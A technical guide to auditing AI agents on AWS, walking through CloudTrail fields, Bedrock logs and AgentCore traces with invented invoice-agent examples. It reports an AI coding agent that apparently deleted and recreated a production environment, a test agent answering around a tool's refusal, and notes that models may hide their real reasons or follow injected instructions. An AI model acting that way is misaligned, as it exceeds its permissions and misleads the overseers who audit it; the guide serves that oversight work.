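# Logging and investigating the actions of AI agents with AWS CloudTrail and CloudWatch

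## What CloudTrail and CloudWatch record, and under whose name

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out storage, servers, databases and AI models over the internet. Two of its services, which predate the AI agents they now track, keep most of the records an investigator will want when something goes wrong. CloudTrail, the audit service, writes an entry in JSON, a text format, for each request it covers and includes the identity behind the request. CloudWatch, the monitoring service, stores the logs that applications write and raises alarms based on them.

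Suppose a company keeps its invoices in a bucket, which is a container for files in Amazon S3, the AWS storage service. One morning the bucket is empty. An AI agent and several engineers had permission to delete from it. The company needs to find out what happened and who or what did it.

An agent is an AI model that works through a task by choosing and calling tools over several steps. The model only produces text. When that text names a tool, such as one that deletes a file, the program around the model sends a request to an AWS service's API (the operations that outside programs may call). The request specifies an operation and includes credentials, much like a request from a script or an engineer. According to AWS's CloudTrail FAQ, CloudTrail records API calls from any client, so it records the agent's requests in the same way as everyone else's. Whether an investigator can tell the agent's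 requests from the engineers' depends mostly on the credentials.

### Roles and role sessions

Programs on AWS commonly get their credentials through a role in Identity and Access Management (IAM), the part of AWS that controls who may do what. AWS's *IAM roles* explains that a user account belongs to one person, while a role is meant for anyone who needs it and has no password or permanent key. The role's trust policy lists who may take it on, which can include people, other roles, AWS services and users from an outside login system. Its permissions policy lists what the holder may do. A user who takes on a role can't use their own permissions until they leave it.

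Taking on a role starts a role session. The caller calls AssumeRole and gets back a temporary access key ID, secret key and token. AWS's *AssumeRole* gives a default session length of one hour, a minimum of 15 minutes, and a maximum of 12 hours if the role allows it. An agent that works overnight on the default setting will use several sessions, and the investigator has to collect them all.

The caller must also give the session a name of 2 to 64 characters. AWS recommends using the name to tell sessions apart when several users share a role. An administrator can require it to be the caller's own user name, but otherwise the caller can choose almost any name. In an example from an AWS incident response guide, an intruder deletes S3 files from a session named dev-migration-script, and the responders rule out a real migration only after finding no record of one in the deployment logs. An operator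 who wants more reliable identification can add a source identity or session tags when the session begins.

On Amazon EC2, the service for renting servers, a role's temporary credentials are available to every application on the machine, according to AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM*. Two agents on one server, or an agent and a backup script, can therefore act under the same role and session, and the identity fields won't show which one acted.

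### One event, field by field

The invented event below records one deletion in the invoice bucket. It follows the layout in AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* but omits many of the optional fields.

```json
{
  "eventTime": "2026-11-03T02:14:07Z",
  "eventSource": "s3.amazonaws.com",
  "eventName": "DeleteObject",
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "AssumedRole",
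    "principalId": "AROAEXAMPLE:nightly-cleanup",
    "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/StorageMaintenance/nightly-cleanup",
    "accessKeyId": "ASIAEXAMPLE",
    "sessionContext": {
      "sessionIssuer": { "type": "Role", "userName": "StorageMaintenance" },
      "attributes": { "creationDate": "2026-11-03T02:00:41Z" }
    }
  },
  "sourceIPAddress": "203.0.113.20",
  "userAgent": "aws-cli/2.30.0",
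  "requestParameters": { "bucketName": "invoices", "key": "2025/q4.csv" },
  "requestID": "EXAMPLE7F3A",
  "eventCategory": "Data"
}
```

`eventTime` is when the service completed the request, in UTC, according to the clock of the AWS machine that handled it. The clock on the agent's server may differ slightly, which matters when comparing the two logs to the second. Events in CloudTrail log files are in no particular order, so sorting them by `eventTime` is an early step in an investigation.

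CloudTrail records the service in `eventSource` and the operation in `eventName`. Either value can differ from the name you would expect, so a search for the expected name can miss events. For example, CloudWatch appears as `monitoring.amazonaws.com`, and the S3 operation `PutBucketLifecycleConfiguration` appears as `PutBucketLifecycle`.

The `userIdentity` block matters most for attribution, which means establishing which agent performed an action and on whose behalf. The type `AssumedRole` means that the caller used temporary credentials from a role. The `arn` (Amazon Resource Name, AWS's standard form of address) contains, from left to right, the account number, `assumed-role`, the role name `StorageMaintenance` and, after the last slash, the session name `nightly-cleanup`. According to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, the role name also appears as the `userName` inside `sessionIssuer`,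 and the session name also appears after the colon in `principalId`. If an AWS service made the request, the `invokedBy` field identifies it.

An investigator can also work backwards from the session details. `creationDate` is when AWS issued the credentials, here about 13 minutes before the deletion. `accessKeyId` identifies those credentials, so searching for it should find the session's other actions. The AssumeRole request that opened the session has its own CloudTrail event, whose `userIdentity` identifies the caller. According to AWS's guide to logging IAM calls, an investigator can use this event to trace the session to the originating service, the originating user's account or an outside login. If the caller was itself using a role, which AWS calls role chaining, the investigator also needs to find the AssumeRole event for the caller's session.

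`sourceIPAddress` is the network address the request came from, though for calls by AWS services it holds a service's domain name or `AWS Internal`. `userAgent` identifies the client software, not an AI agent. Here it is a version of the AWS command line tool. Client programs supply this text themselves, so it is at best a hint about which software sent the request.

`requestParameters` holds what the caller requested, here the bucket and the key (S3's term for a file's name). If the parameters exceed 100 KB, CloudTrail normally omits them. `responseElements` holds the service's response, but only for operations that change something. It is null for reads, so an investigator can see that someone fetched a file but not what the file contained.

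The sample has no `errorCode` because the request succeeded. A request refused for lack of permission would have the code `AccessDenied`. Repeated refusals are worth reading closely because they show what the agent attempted. According to AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3*, CloudTrail does not deliver logs for S3 requests with invalid credentials.

The service that receives a call generates the `requestID`, and S3 also returns it to the caller. If the agent's program logs this ID, the investigator can match a tool call to its CloudTrail event exactly instead of guessing from timestamps. CloudTrail adds its own `eventID` to each event. Occasionally CloudTrail delivers an event twice, and both copies have the same `eventID`, so anyone counting deletions should count distinct `eventID` values.

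### Management events and data events

The investigator may not have that event. AWS's *CloudTrail concepts* distinguishes management events, which record operations that manage a resource such as a bucket or a role, from data events, which record operations on or inside the resource. CloudTrail logs management events by default. It logs data events only after someone has turned them on for that type of resource, and AWS charges for them. Some operations are not classified as a newcomer would expect, particularly in Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for running AI models and agents.

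| Action | Kind of event | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the bucket itself (DeleteBucket) | Management | Yes |
| Change who may use the bucket (PutBucketPolicy) | Management | Yes |
| Set a rule that expires old files (PutBucketLifecycle) | Management | Yes |
| Read or delete a file (GetObject, DeleteObject) | Data | No |
| Send a prompt to a model on Bedrock (InvokeModel, Converse) | Management | Yes |
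| Call an agent hosted on Bedrock (InvokeAgent) | Data | No |

These defaults are little help in investigating the emptied bucket. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*, CloudTrail records bucket-level calls by default but not requests to the files inside, and turning on data events the next morning will not recover the previous night's requests. AWS's storage blog lists a price of $0.10 per 100,000 data events, so recording a million deletions costs a dollar plus storage. There seems to be little reason to leave data events off for a bucket that a company would miss, though the choice is less clear for a very busy one.

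The S3 console deletes files through a bulk operation, DeleteObjects. Until June 2025, even with data events on, CloudTrail recorded each bulk deletion as a single event that included the caller and the bucket but no file names. AWS (2025) then announced a separate DeleteObject event for each file in the batch. Operators can filter out these extra events, so an investigator should check the settings before drawing conclusions from their absence.

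S3 also deletes files automatically under lifecycle rules, which expire them after a set time. CloudTrail doesn't record these deletions, but S3's separate server access logs do. If the agent set such a rule, the only CloudTrail event might be one PutBucketLifecycle call, perhaps days before the files were deleted. CloudTrail logs that call by default, so it's worth looking for before concluding that the evidence is gone.

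The deletion example in AWS's incident guide could mislead readers in a similar way. The guide reports no CloudTrail events from the intruder's session for about 14 minutes before the first deletion and interprets the gap as time spent preparing. But the S3 access log in the guide shows the same session copying two of the files about three minutes into that gap. The guide doesn't discuss the discrepancy, but it would be explained if data events were switched off, because CloudTrail records object-level operations such as copying a file only as data events.

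### Retention, delay and search

Every AWS account has CloudTrail event history without any setup. It is a searchable record of the past 90 days of management events, and it does not include data events. It is free, and nobody can edit it. It covers one AWS Region (a geographic group of data centres) at a time, and each search can filter by a time range and one attribute, such as the event name.

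A longer or fuller record requires a trail, which delivers chosen events to an S3 bucket and optionally to other services. The files stay there indefinitely unless the owner sets a rule to remove them, and optional digest files let an investigator check that nobody has altered them. Trails created in the console cover all enabled Regions, but the command line tool creates single-Region trails by default, which would miss most of what an agent did in other Regions. A company with many accounts can run one organization trail over all of them. Users in the member accounts cannot switch it off, and the same restriction should apply to an agent working in one of those accounts.

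AWS's pages give slightly different delivery times for CloudTrail events. The FAQ gives a typical delay of under five minutes. *Working with CloudTrail log files* gives an average of about five minutes, which AWS does not guarantee. The S3 logging page lists delivery every five minutes for data events and every 15 for management events. An event's absence from the log in the first 15 minutes is therefore weak evidence that the action didn't happen. CloudTrail also sometimes adds events late, with a note of the reason. S3's server access logs take a few hours to arrive.

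Amazon Athena can run SQL queries directly on trail files in S3. AWS used to recommend CloudTrail Lake, a managed store with built-in SQL queries, and older guides still do. According to AWS's *CloudTrail Lake availability change*, Lake closed to new customers from 31 May 2026. Existing customers can keep using it, but it will receive only critical fixes and security updates. AWS now recommends CloudWatch, which offers three query languages, including SQL, but doesn't support the nested SQL queries that Lake allows. Customers who move to CloudWatch can't transfer events from before 2023.

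### What CloudWatch adds

CloudWatch sorts logs into log groups, typically one for each application or source, and each group contains streams of entries in time order. A metric is a number tracked over time, such as errors per minute or the count of log entries that match a pattern. An alarm notifies someone when a metric crosses a threshold. CloudWatch also stores traces. For an agent, a trace is the record of one run. It consists of spans, which are timed steps such as a call to the model or to a tool.

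CloudTrail events can also go into a log group. A trail can copy them there using an IAM role that the operator provides, or CloudWatch can take them directly, without a trail, for a total of $0.75 per gigabyte. At AWS's average of about 1,500 bytes an event, a gigabyte is roughly 670,000 events. Once the events are in a log group, an operator can search them alongside the agent's own logs or set an alarm on events such as changes to firewall rules. A trail can also send events to Amazon EventBridge, which matches them against rules and passes them to other programs, so that a particular operation can start an automatic response.

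None of this is likely to stop a fast deletion. In the incident guide's example, the intruder deleted three files in 13 seconds, so an alarm that waits minutes for its event would go off after the files were gone. Alarms are more useful against slow or repetitive trouble, as is CloudTrail Insights, an optional feature that builds a baseline of an account's usual rate of calls and flags departures from it. One of AWS's examples is a jump from at most 20 bucket deletions a minute to an average of 100.

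### Instructions and reasoning

CloudTrail's records about the invoice bucket cover only requests to AWS. A command that the agent ran on its own machine, or a web page it read, produces no event unless it led to an AWS request. A call to a model on Bedrock is an AWS request, but CloudTrail records little about it. In the sample InvokeModel event in AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*, the only request parameter is the model's ID and the response field is null, so the event contains neither the prompt nor the answer. When the model streams its reply, CloudTrail adds a second event with the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process), which shows an investigator how long the input and reply were. AWS's example lists 18,694 tokens in and 356 out.

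The text of prompts and replies has to come from Bedrock's optional model invocation log or from the logs and traces that the agent's program sends to CloudWatch. Without these, CloudTrail can still show that the session nightly-cleanup, under the role StorageMaintenance, deleted a file at 02:14 UTC. But the event would be the same whether an engineer had told the agent to clear out old invoices, the agent had followed a malicious instruction hidden in a document it read, or it had confused two buckets.

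## One agent run on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, followed through its logs

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is the AWS service for hosting agents. Its Runtime runs the agent's program, and its Gateway connects the agent to tools. Other parts handle memory and identity and provide two built-in tools, a code interpreter and a web browser. According to AWS's *Getting started*, the Runtime works with any open-source agent framework and any model. Two agents on the same service can therefore leave quite different logs.

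This invented run takes place on 20 October 2026, two weeks before the files vanish from the invoice bucket. At 09:31 UTC a clerk asks the company's agent, invoice-helper, whether a customer called Harbour Foods has paid its September invoice. The agent's program sends the question to a model on Bedrock, and the model replies with a request to call a tool, `get_invoices`. The Gateway passes the request to a Lambda function (a small program that AWS runs on demand), which reads a file from the bucket. The program sends the matching row back to the model, and the model writes that Harbour Foods paid on 14 October.

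In November the company finds out that Harbour Foods hasn't paid. The agent had opened `2025/q3.csv`, the previous year's file, which lists a September invoice that the customer did pay on 14 October. No request failed, so there is no error to search for, and nothing in the answer would have made the clerk suspicious.

### What has to be on before the run

Three records could help: CloudTrail, the model invocation log (Bedrock's optional record of prompts and replies) and the agent's traces in CloudWatch. Most of this logging is off by default.

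| Record | Default | Where it goes | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudTrail events for model calls | On | Event history, or a trail | No prompt or reply |
| CloudTrail events for Gateway tool calls | Off | A trail's S3 bucket | Arguments and results redacted |
| CloudTrail events for reading S3 files | Off | A trail's S3 bucket | No file contents |
| Model invocation log | Off | CloudWatch Logs, S3 or both | 100 KB per prompt or reply within the entry |
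| Runtime logs | Log group created | CloudWatch Logs | Custom entries only if the program writes them |
| Gateway logs | No destination set | CloudWatch Logs, S3 or Firehose | Start only once someone sets a destination |
| Traces | Off | CloudWatch Logs | Depend on the agent's instrumentation |

By default, AgentCore sends CloudWatch mainly metrics, such as session counts, delays and error rates. Barking Iguana's *Tracing an Agent's Decisions in Production*, a tutorial with a worked AgentCore example, points out that these are aggregates and can't explain an individual run. In the invoice case, they wouldn't show any sign of a problem.

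AWS's *Add observability to your Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resources* describes several steps for setting up traces. An administrator turns on CloudWatch Transaction Search, which stores spans as searchable log entries, once for the account. The developer adds AWS's version of OpenTelemetry, an open standard and set of tools for recording what software does, and starts the agent through it. AgentCore's own spans for resources such as the Gateway are turned on separately for each resource. Some data may appear after only one of these steps, which could make the setup look complete when it isn't.

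### The clerk's question and the first model call

The clerk's application starts the run by calling InvokeAgentRuntime with the question and a session ID. CloudTrail probably treats this call as a data event, as it does InvokeAgent, the similar call for Bedrock's older agents. If so, a company on default settings has no CloudTrail event for the start of the run. The model invocation log has no entry for the run yet either, because the agent hasn't called a model.

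The trace starts here and covers one request and its response. OpenTelemetry generates a trace ID if the application doesn't supply one. An AgentCore session groups the traces of a whole conversation. It is unrelated to the IAM role session, and a single role session may well serve many conversations.

Next the program uses the agent's execution role to call Converse, the Bedrock operation for sending messages to a model. CloudTrail logs this call by default, with the time, the role session and the model. If the reply streams, CloudTrail adds a second event with the same event name and identity as the first. AWS warns that only `eventType` tells them apart, so a count of model calls should include only events of the type `AwsApiCall`. The second event gives the Region where the model ran, which can differ from the Region that recorded the call.

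Each entry in the model invocation log contains the caller's role session, the model, a request ID, token counts and the full body of the request and the reply, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. In this run, the request includes the developer's standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the clerk's question. The model's reply to that question contains the mistake, a request for `get_invoices` with the period `2025-q3`.

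Two limits of the log could hide it. Each entry holds bodies of up to 100 KB, and anything larger goes to S3 as a separate object. If the log goes only to CloudWatch, the operator has to name an S3 location for these objects, or the longest prompts may be missing. At roughly four characters a token, the 18,694-token prompt in AWS's streaming example is about 75 KB, so a long agent run will pass the limit fairly soon. The log also covers only calls through Bedrock's `bedrock-runtime` endpoint (the address that programs send requests to). Even when logging is on for the account, it doesn't capture calls through `bedrock-mantle`, a newer endpoint that accepts requests in OpenAI's format.

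### The tool call

The Gateway offers its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to reach tools on a server. AWS also runs an MCP server of its own for coding assistants, with its own CloudTrail events. If data events are on for the Gateway, the tool call produces an event like this one, which follows the sample in AWS's *Understanding Gateway CloudTrail Events* but is invented and much shortened:

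```json
{
  "eventTime": "2026-10-20T09:31:06Z",
  "eventName": "InvokeGateway",
  "userIdentity": { "type": "AWSAccount", "accountId": "anonymous" },
  "requestParameters": { "body": {
    "method": "tools/call",
    "params": { "name": "InvoiceTarget___get_invoices", "arguments": "REDACTED" }
  } },
  "responseElements": { "body": {
    "result": { "isError": false, "content": "REDACTED" }
  } },
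  "additionalEventData": {
    "jwt": { "claims": { "sub": "7f3c0e52-EXAMPLE" } },
    "downstreamRequestIds": [ "EXAMPLE9KQ2" ]
  }
}
```

In CloudTrail events for the Gateway, the `userIdentity` block, usually the most useful part of an event, shows only `anonymous`. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway event types* explains that callers identify themselves with a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed statement of who the bearer is, instead of AWS credentials. CloudTrail copies parts of the token into the event, including `sub`, the subject. AWS advises against using an email address there and suggests a random identifier. A company that follows this advice also needs a separate list that links identifiers to people.

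`sub` can be traced to a person only if the token was issued for one. In the invented run, the agent passes on a token issued for the clerk. The claims in AWS's sample look more like those of a client program. If they are, every user's tool calls would have the same subject.

The Gateway also puts errors in an unusual place, inside `responseElements`, so a search for `AccessDenied` in the usual `errorCode` field will miss requests it refused. The event name is uncertain too. AWS's samples, from the service's preview in July 2025, have `InvokeMcp`, while AWS's list of event types has `InvokeGateway`. Filtering on the resource type `AWS::BedrockAgentCore::Gateway` works with either name.

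The trace can reveal the mistake here, but CloudTrail can't, because it records the tool's name and not the period that the model asked for. In July 2026 Jinno (2026), in *[Update] I tried out the new feature where Amazon Bedrock AgentCore trace* ran a small agent on AgentCore with a tool for adding numbers. Jinno made the tool refuse any number above 1,000, then asked the agent to add 2,000 and 500. The trace's spans contained the question, the arguments `a=2000` and `b=500`, and the error that the tool returned.

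The agent in that test apologised that its tool couldn't handle such numbers, then answered 2,500 anyway. The answer is right, but the trace shows that it didn't come from the tool. That would matter to a company that had told its auditors that all arithmetic went through a checked tool.

### The file and the answer

The Lambda function reads the file under its own execution role, not the agent's. If data events are enabled for the bucket, CloudTrail records a GetObject call with the key `2025/q3.csv`. This is the only point in the run where someone could find the mistake from CloudTrail alone, by noticing the year in the key.

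The agent's spans show that the tool ran and what it returned, but not what happened inside it. To see that, the developer has to instrument the function too. Barking Iguana describes adding AWS's OpenTelemetry layer to the function and setting one environment variable, after which the function's calls to other services appear under the agent's trace.

The program then makes a second Converse call. The new invocation log entry contains the original question again, the model's tool request, the tool's result (the row from the file) as the program passed it to the model, and the final reply. If the program shortened the result, the log contains the shortened version, which is what matters for understanding the reply.

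The log can't show that a tool call took place, though. The model only outputs a request for one, and the program may block the request, change its arguments or hold it for approval. The investigator needs the Gateway event or the tool's span as evidence that the call happened. None of the three records proves that the final text reached the clerk's screen, so the investigator needs the application's own log for that.

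| Question | CloudTrail | Model invocation log | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who? | Role session, or the token's subject at the Gateway | Role session, plus any tags the caller adds | Agent and conversation; the user only if the program adds one |
| What? | Operation, tool name, file name | Model called, tool requested | Each recorded model and tool call |
| When? | To the second | Time of each model call | Start and end of each step |
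| With what input? | Some parameters, no prompt | Full prompt | Messages and arguments, if recorded |
| With what result? | Success or error | Full reply; tool result in the next prompt | Tool result or error, if recorded |
| Why? | Nothing | Instructions, and any reasoning the model returned | Order of steps, and messages if recorded |

With all three, the company can quickly rule out the tool as the cause, because the model's request specified 2025 and the function returned 2025. Barking Iguana gives a similar example, in which an agent tells a subscriber that no refund is due. The spans point to a refund calculator, the invocation log shows that the model passed it zero weeks, and the function's own trace shows that it worked normally. With the default settings, the invoice investigator would have only two Converse events a few seconds apart, with no record of the tool, the file or the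 clerk.

### Joining the records

Within CloudWatch, the trace ID is the main way to find the records of a run. Since July 2026, new AgentCore agents have sent their spans, structured logs and printed output to one log group per agent. Older agents still send spans to a log group shared across the account unless the operator changes a setting. Jinno searched the new kind of log group for the trace ID of a run with a single question (125 plus 417), and the search returned 10 spans, 22 structured log entries and 13 lines of output. Such a search may miss text printed with Python's plain `print` command, because that text doesn't get a trace ID.

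None of AWS's sample CloudTrail events for Bedrock or the Gateway contains a trace ID, so an investigator needs the AWS request ID to get from a trace to CloudTrail. The invocation log records a request ID as `requestId`, and CloudTrail records one as `requestID`. The two should match for a Converse call, but AWS's page on the log doesn't say so, and an operator should check one call before an incident. If the agent's program also writes that ID beside the trace ID in its own log, the investigator can match all three records exactly.

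The invocation log offers another way. Bedrock fills in every field except `requestMetadata`, a set of tags that the caller can add to each request. AWS suggests tags such as a team name, but a program could also put its trace ID there. An investigator can trust that tag only as much as they trust the program that wrote it.

Events are harder to link beyond the Gateway. The `downstreamRequestIds` field in the Gateway's event seems to list the requests the Gateway made to carry out the call. If the tool is an AWS service, that ID should identify the service's own event. In the invoice run, it probably identifies only the call that started the Lambda function. The function's read from S3 is a separate request with its own ID, and unless the function logged that ID, nothing links the read to the clerk's question.

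The investigator then has to match by role and time, which works when requests are far enough apart. If two clerks ask about different customers within the same second, both reads come from the function's role and both S3 events are stamped 09:31:06. The reads are of different files, but the investigator can't tell which clerk caused which read. A more precise time in the trace doesn't help, because CloudTrail records times only to the second. Role sessions can narrow the search but can't identify the clerk, since a hosted agent uses one execution role for all its users.

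The AgentCore session ID helps investigators find the rest of the conversation. The wrong year might come from something the clerk said three questions earlier, in a different trace. The application has to send the same session ID with each request, or the traces will look like unrelated conversations.

### What an agent should log

AWS's Well-Architected Agentic AI Lens sets out general recommended practices for agents. One of these, *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, recommends JSON entries with a timestamp, trace ID, agent ID, session ID, operation type, decision rationale and outcome. It also advises against logging only errors, which would leave the log of the invoice run empty. But the list omits the user, tool arguments and model version, all of which the invoice investigation needs.

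OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI fill some of the gaps by standardising field names. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the agent's ID, name and version, the conversation, the model requested and the model that generated the response. The two models can differ, for instance when a general model name points to a newer version. TinyFish argues that the conventions identify the software that ran but not who authorised it to act or under what limits, which an auditor will want to know. In the Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list traceable identity and auditability as two of ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

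The entry below, also invented, is what invoice-helper could write for its tool call. Names that start with `gen_ai` come from OpenTelemetry.

```json
{
  "timestamp": "2026-10-20T09:31:06.412Z",
  "schema_version": "invoice-log-3",
  "trace_id": "EXAMPLE6b1f",
  "span_id": "EXAMPLE55c7",
  "session.id": "EXAMPLEd7a1",
  "gen_ai.operation.name": "execute_tool",
  "gen_ai.agent.id": "invoice-helper",
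  "gen_ai.agent.version": "2026-10-02",
  "gen_ai.response.model": "example-model-v2",
  "user_id": "7f3c0e52-EXAMPLE",
  "gen_ai.tool.name": "get_invoices",
  "gen_ai.tool.call.arguments": { "customer": "C-1042", "period": "2025-q3" },
  "decision": "allowed",
  "decided_by": "read-invoices-policy-v4",
  "approval": null,
  "outcome": "success",
  "result": { "rows": 1, "sha256": "EXAMPLE", "stored_as": "results/EXAMPLE" },
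  "aws_request_ids": [ "EXAMPLE9KQ2" ],
  "role_session": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/InvoiceHelper/EXAMPLE",
  "stated_reason": "September is in the third quarter, so I need the Q3 file."
}
```

| Fields | Reason to keep them |
|---|---|
| `timestamp`, `schema_version` | Put entries in order, and tell a later reader which field names applied |
| `trace_id`, `span_id`, `session.id` | Find the run, the step and the rest of the conversation |
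| `gen_ai.operation.name` | Separates tool calls from model calls |
| `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.agent.version` | Lead to the exact instructions and code in use that day |
| `gen_ai.response.model` | A model update can change behaviour when the agent's code hasn't changed |
| `user_id` | Names the person behind the request without exposing an email address |
| `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | CloudTrail redacts the arguments; here they contain the mistake |
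| `decision`, `decided_by` | Show whether the program let the call through, and under which rule |
| `approval` | Names the person who agreed to a risky call, when, and to what |
| `outcome`, `result` | Separate a failed tool from a misused result; the hash, a digital fingerprint, exposes later changes |
| `aws_request_ids`, `role_session` | Join the entry to CloudTrail |
| `stated_reason` | Keeps the model's explanation apart from the facts |

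The program should also write an entry for a refused call, with `decision` set to `refused` and no result. A call can be refused in several places, each of which leaves different evidence. If IAM refuses it, the AWS service's event may have an `AccessDenied` code. The Gateway's refusals are in its own data events. Bedrock's guardrails, which filter what goes into and comes out of a model, produce ApplyGuardrail events if someone has turned them on, but when several guardrails check the same text, the event doesn't identify which one blocked it. If the agent's own program blocks a call before sending it, AWS never receives a request, so the attempt is recorded only in the agent's log.

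The log entry for an approval should include the approver's name, the time, and the arguments the approver saw, or a hash of them. Without the arguments or hash, the log would look the same whether the agent deleted the one file the person had agreed to delete or a whole folder.

The OpenTelemetry names aren't settled. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that as of 21 August they were still marked as in development and the new repository had no official release. According to a version history by the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name` and changed how messages are stored. Version 1.38 added details of tool calls, and 1.39 added MCP.

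Jinno's test in July 2026 still produced `gen_ai.system` and the older style of message. This is expected, because OpenTelemetry tells developers of existing tools not to switch versions by default. But a saved search for the new name would have returned nothing, and an investigator in a hurry could conclude that nothing had happened. The `schema_version` field is included for this reason.

### Cost and privacy

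Data events are cheap, and turning them off to save money seems hard to justify for a Gateway whose tools can change or delete things. Cost is still the most common objection to this logging. AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail Data Event Logging for Gateway* warns that a busy Gateway can quickly generate thousands of logs and advises operators to consider how long to leave data events on.

Logging the full text costs more, because an agent usually sends the model the whole conversation again at every step. If each step adds 5 KB and the run takes 20 model calls, the logged prompts add up to about 1,050 KB, of which only 100 KB is new. Storing each message once and referring to it afterwards would remove most of the repetition, but the company must then be able to rebuild exactly what the model received. It is cheaper to keep the full invocation log in S3 for a short time and the compact entries for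 longer.

How long to keep logs is a matter of judgement. AWS suggests 7 to 14 days for debugging logs, 30 to 90 days for operational logs and one to seven years for compliance logs. Prompts are bulky and developers use them for debugging, so a company could easily give them the shortest retention period. The invoice company learned of its mistake some weeks after the run, when a log kept for 14 days would already have been deleted.

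Another way to save money is sampling, which means keeping only a share of the traces. Sampling suits performance work, since one run in ten is enough to measure an average delay. But an investigator looking for one particular run would have only a one in ten chance of finding it. Keeping every run that contains an error would still have discarded the invoice run, where every step succeeded. It might be better to keep the compact entry for every tool call and sample only the full text, with no sampling for agents that can delete data or move money.

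The privacy objection is stronger. Prompts contain whatever people type and whatever the agent reads, so a full log may contain customer data from systems with much stricter access rules. OpenTelemetry makes message content opt-in partly for this reason. But Jinno deployed a standard AWS template and found the user's questions in the spans anyway, so developers can't rely on that default. Deleting the agent doesn't delete its log group, so the logs and the prompts in them remained after the agent was gone.

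AWS recommends removing personal data before it reaches the log, and suggests using the sensitive information filters in Bedrock's guardrails. This protects people but can also destroy evidence. If the filter replaces every customer name with the same blank, nobody can tell whether the agent looked up Harbour Foods or another customer. Replacing each name with a consistent code, such as `C-1042`, keeps customers distinguishable, and the list matching codes to names can be stored separately, where fewer people have access. The program should remove passwords and access keys entirely, because no investigation needs their full values.

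With one log group per agent, an administrator can set permissions and encryption keys for each agent's logs, so the team that runs the invoice agent can be kept from reading the personnel agent's prompts. An agent also shouldn't be able to change its own logs. For important logs, AWS recommends S3 with Object Lock in compliance mode, which stops anyone from altering or deleting the files for a set period. It also suggests keeping the Gateway's CloudTrail files in a separate account.

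By default, the agent's program runs under an execution role that can change the rules on who may write to log groups. The role needs this permission, `logs:PutResourcePolicy`, to send spans to the agent's own log group. An operator who wants the logs to count as independent evidence should limit the permission as far as AgentCore allows and send copies of the logs somewhere the role can't reach.

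### The model's stated reasons

The Lens calls for a "decision rationale". In the sample entry, the rationale is that September is in the third quarter, so the agent needs the Q3 file. This is true but doesn't mention the year, which is where the run went wrong. An investigator who read only this field would probably conclude that the agent had reasoned correctly and the tool was at fault.

The text is still worth keeping. If the model had written that it was using last year's file because of an instruction in a document, the investigator would know to look for that instruction. Written reasoning can also show that the model had identified a rule before breaking it. But the reasoning is also model output, and it is not guaranteed to describe the process that produced the tool call. The model might have picked 2025 because the standing instructions used that year in an example, then written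 a sentence that justified only the quarter.

A model may also choose an action without writing out its reasons, or write reasons that hide the real one, so even a complete log of what it wrote could leave out the reason that mattered. Bengio and colleagues treat legibility as a separate principle from auditability, and they call for evaluations that still work when a model may be concealing that its goals differ from its developers'.

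It is safer to start from what the model received. In the invoice run, the invocation log shows that the prompt never gave the current date, so the model had to guess the year. The company can test this by sending the same prompt to the same model version 20 times, then 20 times with the date added. If the model chooses 2025 in most of the first set and 2026 in nearly all of the second, the missing date is very likely the cause, regardless of what the model wrote about quarters.

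## Coding assistants that use an engineer's own role

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, went down in one of AWS's two Regions in mainland China. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had caused the outage, but Amazon blamed user error.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account, which is based on four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS normally requires. Amazon employees also described a second incident,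 involving Amazon Q Developer.

Amazon replied the next day that the cause was misconfigured access controls. It wrote that a badly configured role could cause the same trouble with any developer tool or without one. The event affected one service in one of 39 Regions, and no customer asked about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", that AI was involved only by coincidence, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use.

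Both accounts include an interruption of Cost Explorer, an AI tool in use at the time, and an engineer whose role had overly broad permissions. A spokesperson confirmed the interruption to Reuters. According to The Decoder, the new safeguards fit poorly with the claim of user error. But it is hard to infer much from them, because a second reviewer would help whether the person or the agent was at fault.

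| Question | Financial Times | Amazon | Records that could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long did it last? | 13 hours | "Brief" | CloudWatch metrics for the service |
| What deleted the environment? | Kiro | No direct answer | Kiro's session history, matched to CloudTrail |
| Did anyone approve it? | No second person had to | Kiro asks by default | Kiro's settings and any approvals it stored |
| Why was it possible? | Kiro had its operator's permissions | Misconfigured role | The role's policies, and CloudTrail events for changes to them |
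| Did a second event affect AWS? | Yes | "Entirely false" | Logs and the internal report for that event |

Amazon doesn't appear to have published any of these records. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but didn't publish it. The newspaper relies on several anonymous sources. Amazon has the records, but it also sells Kiro, so it has a commercial interest in how the cause is explained.

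A similar dispute followed in March, when Fortune (2026) reported that CNBC and the Financial Times had seen internal Amazon documents listing "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". Someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting the documents were for. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI wasn't the cause.

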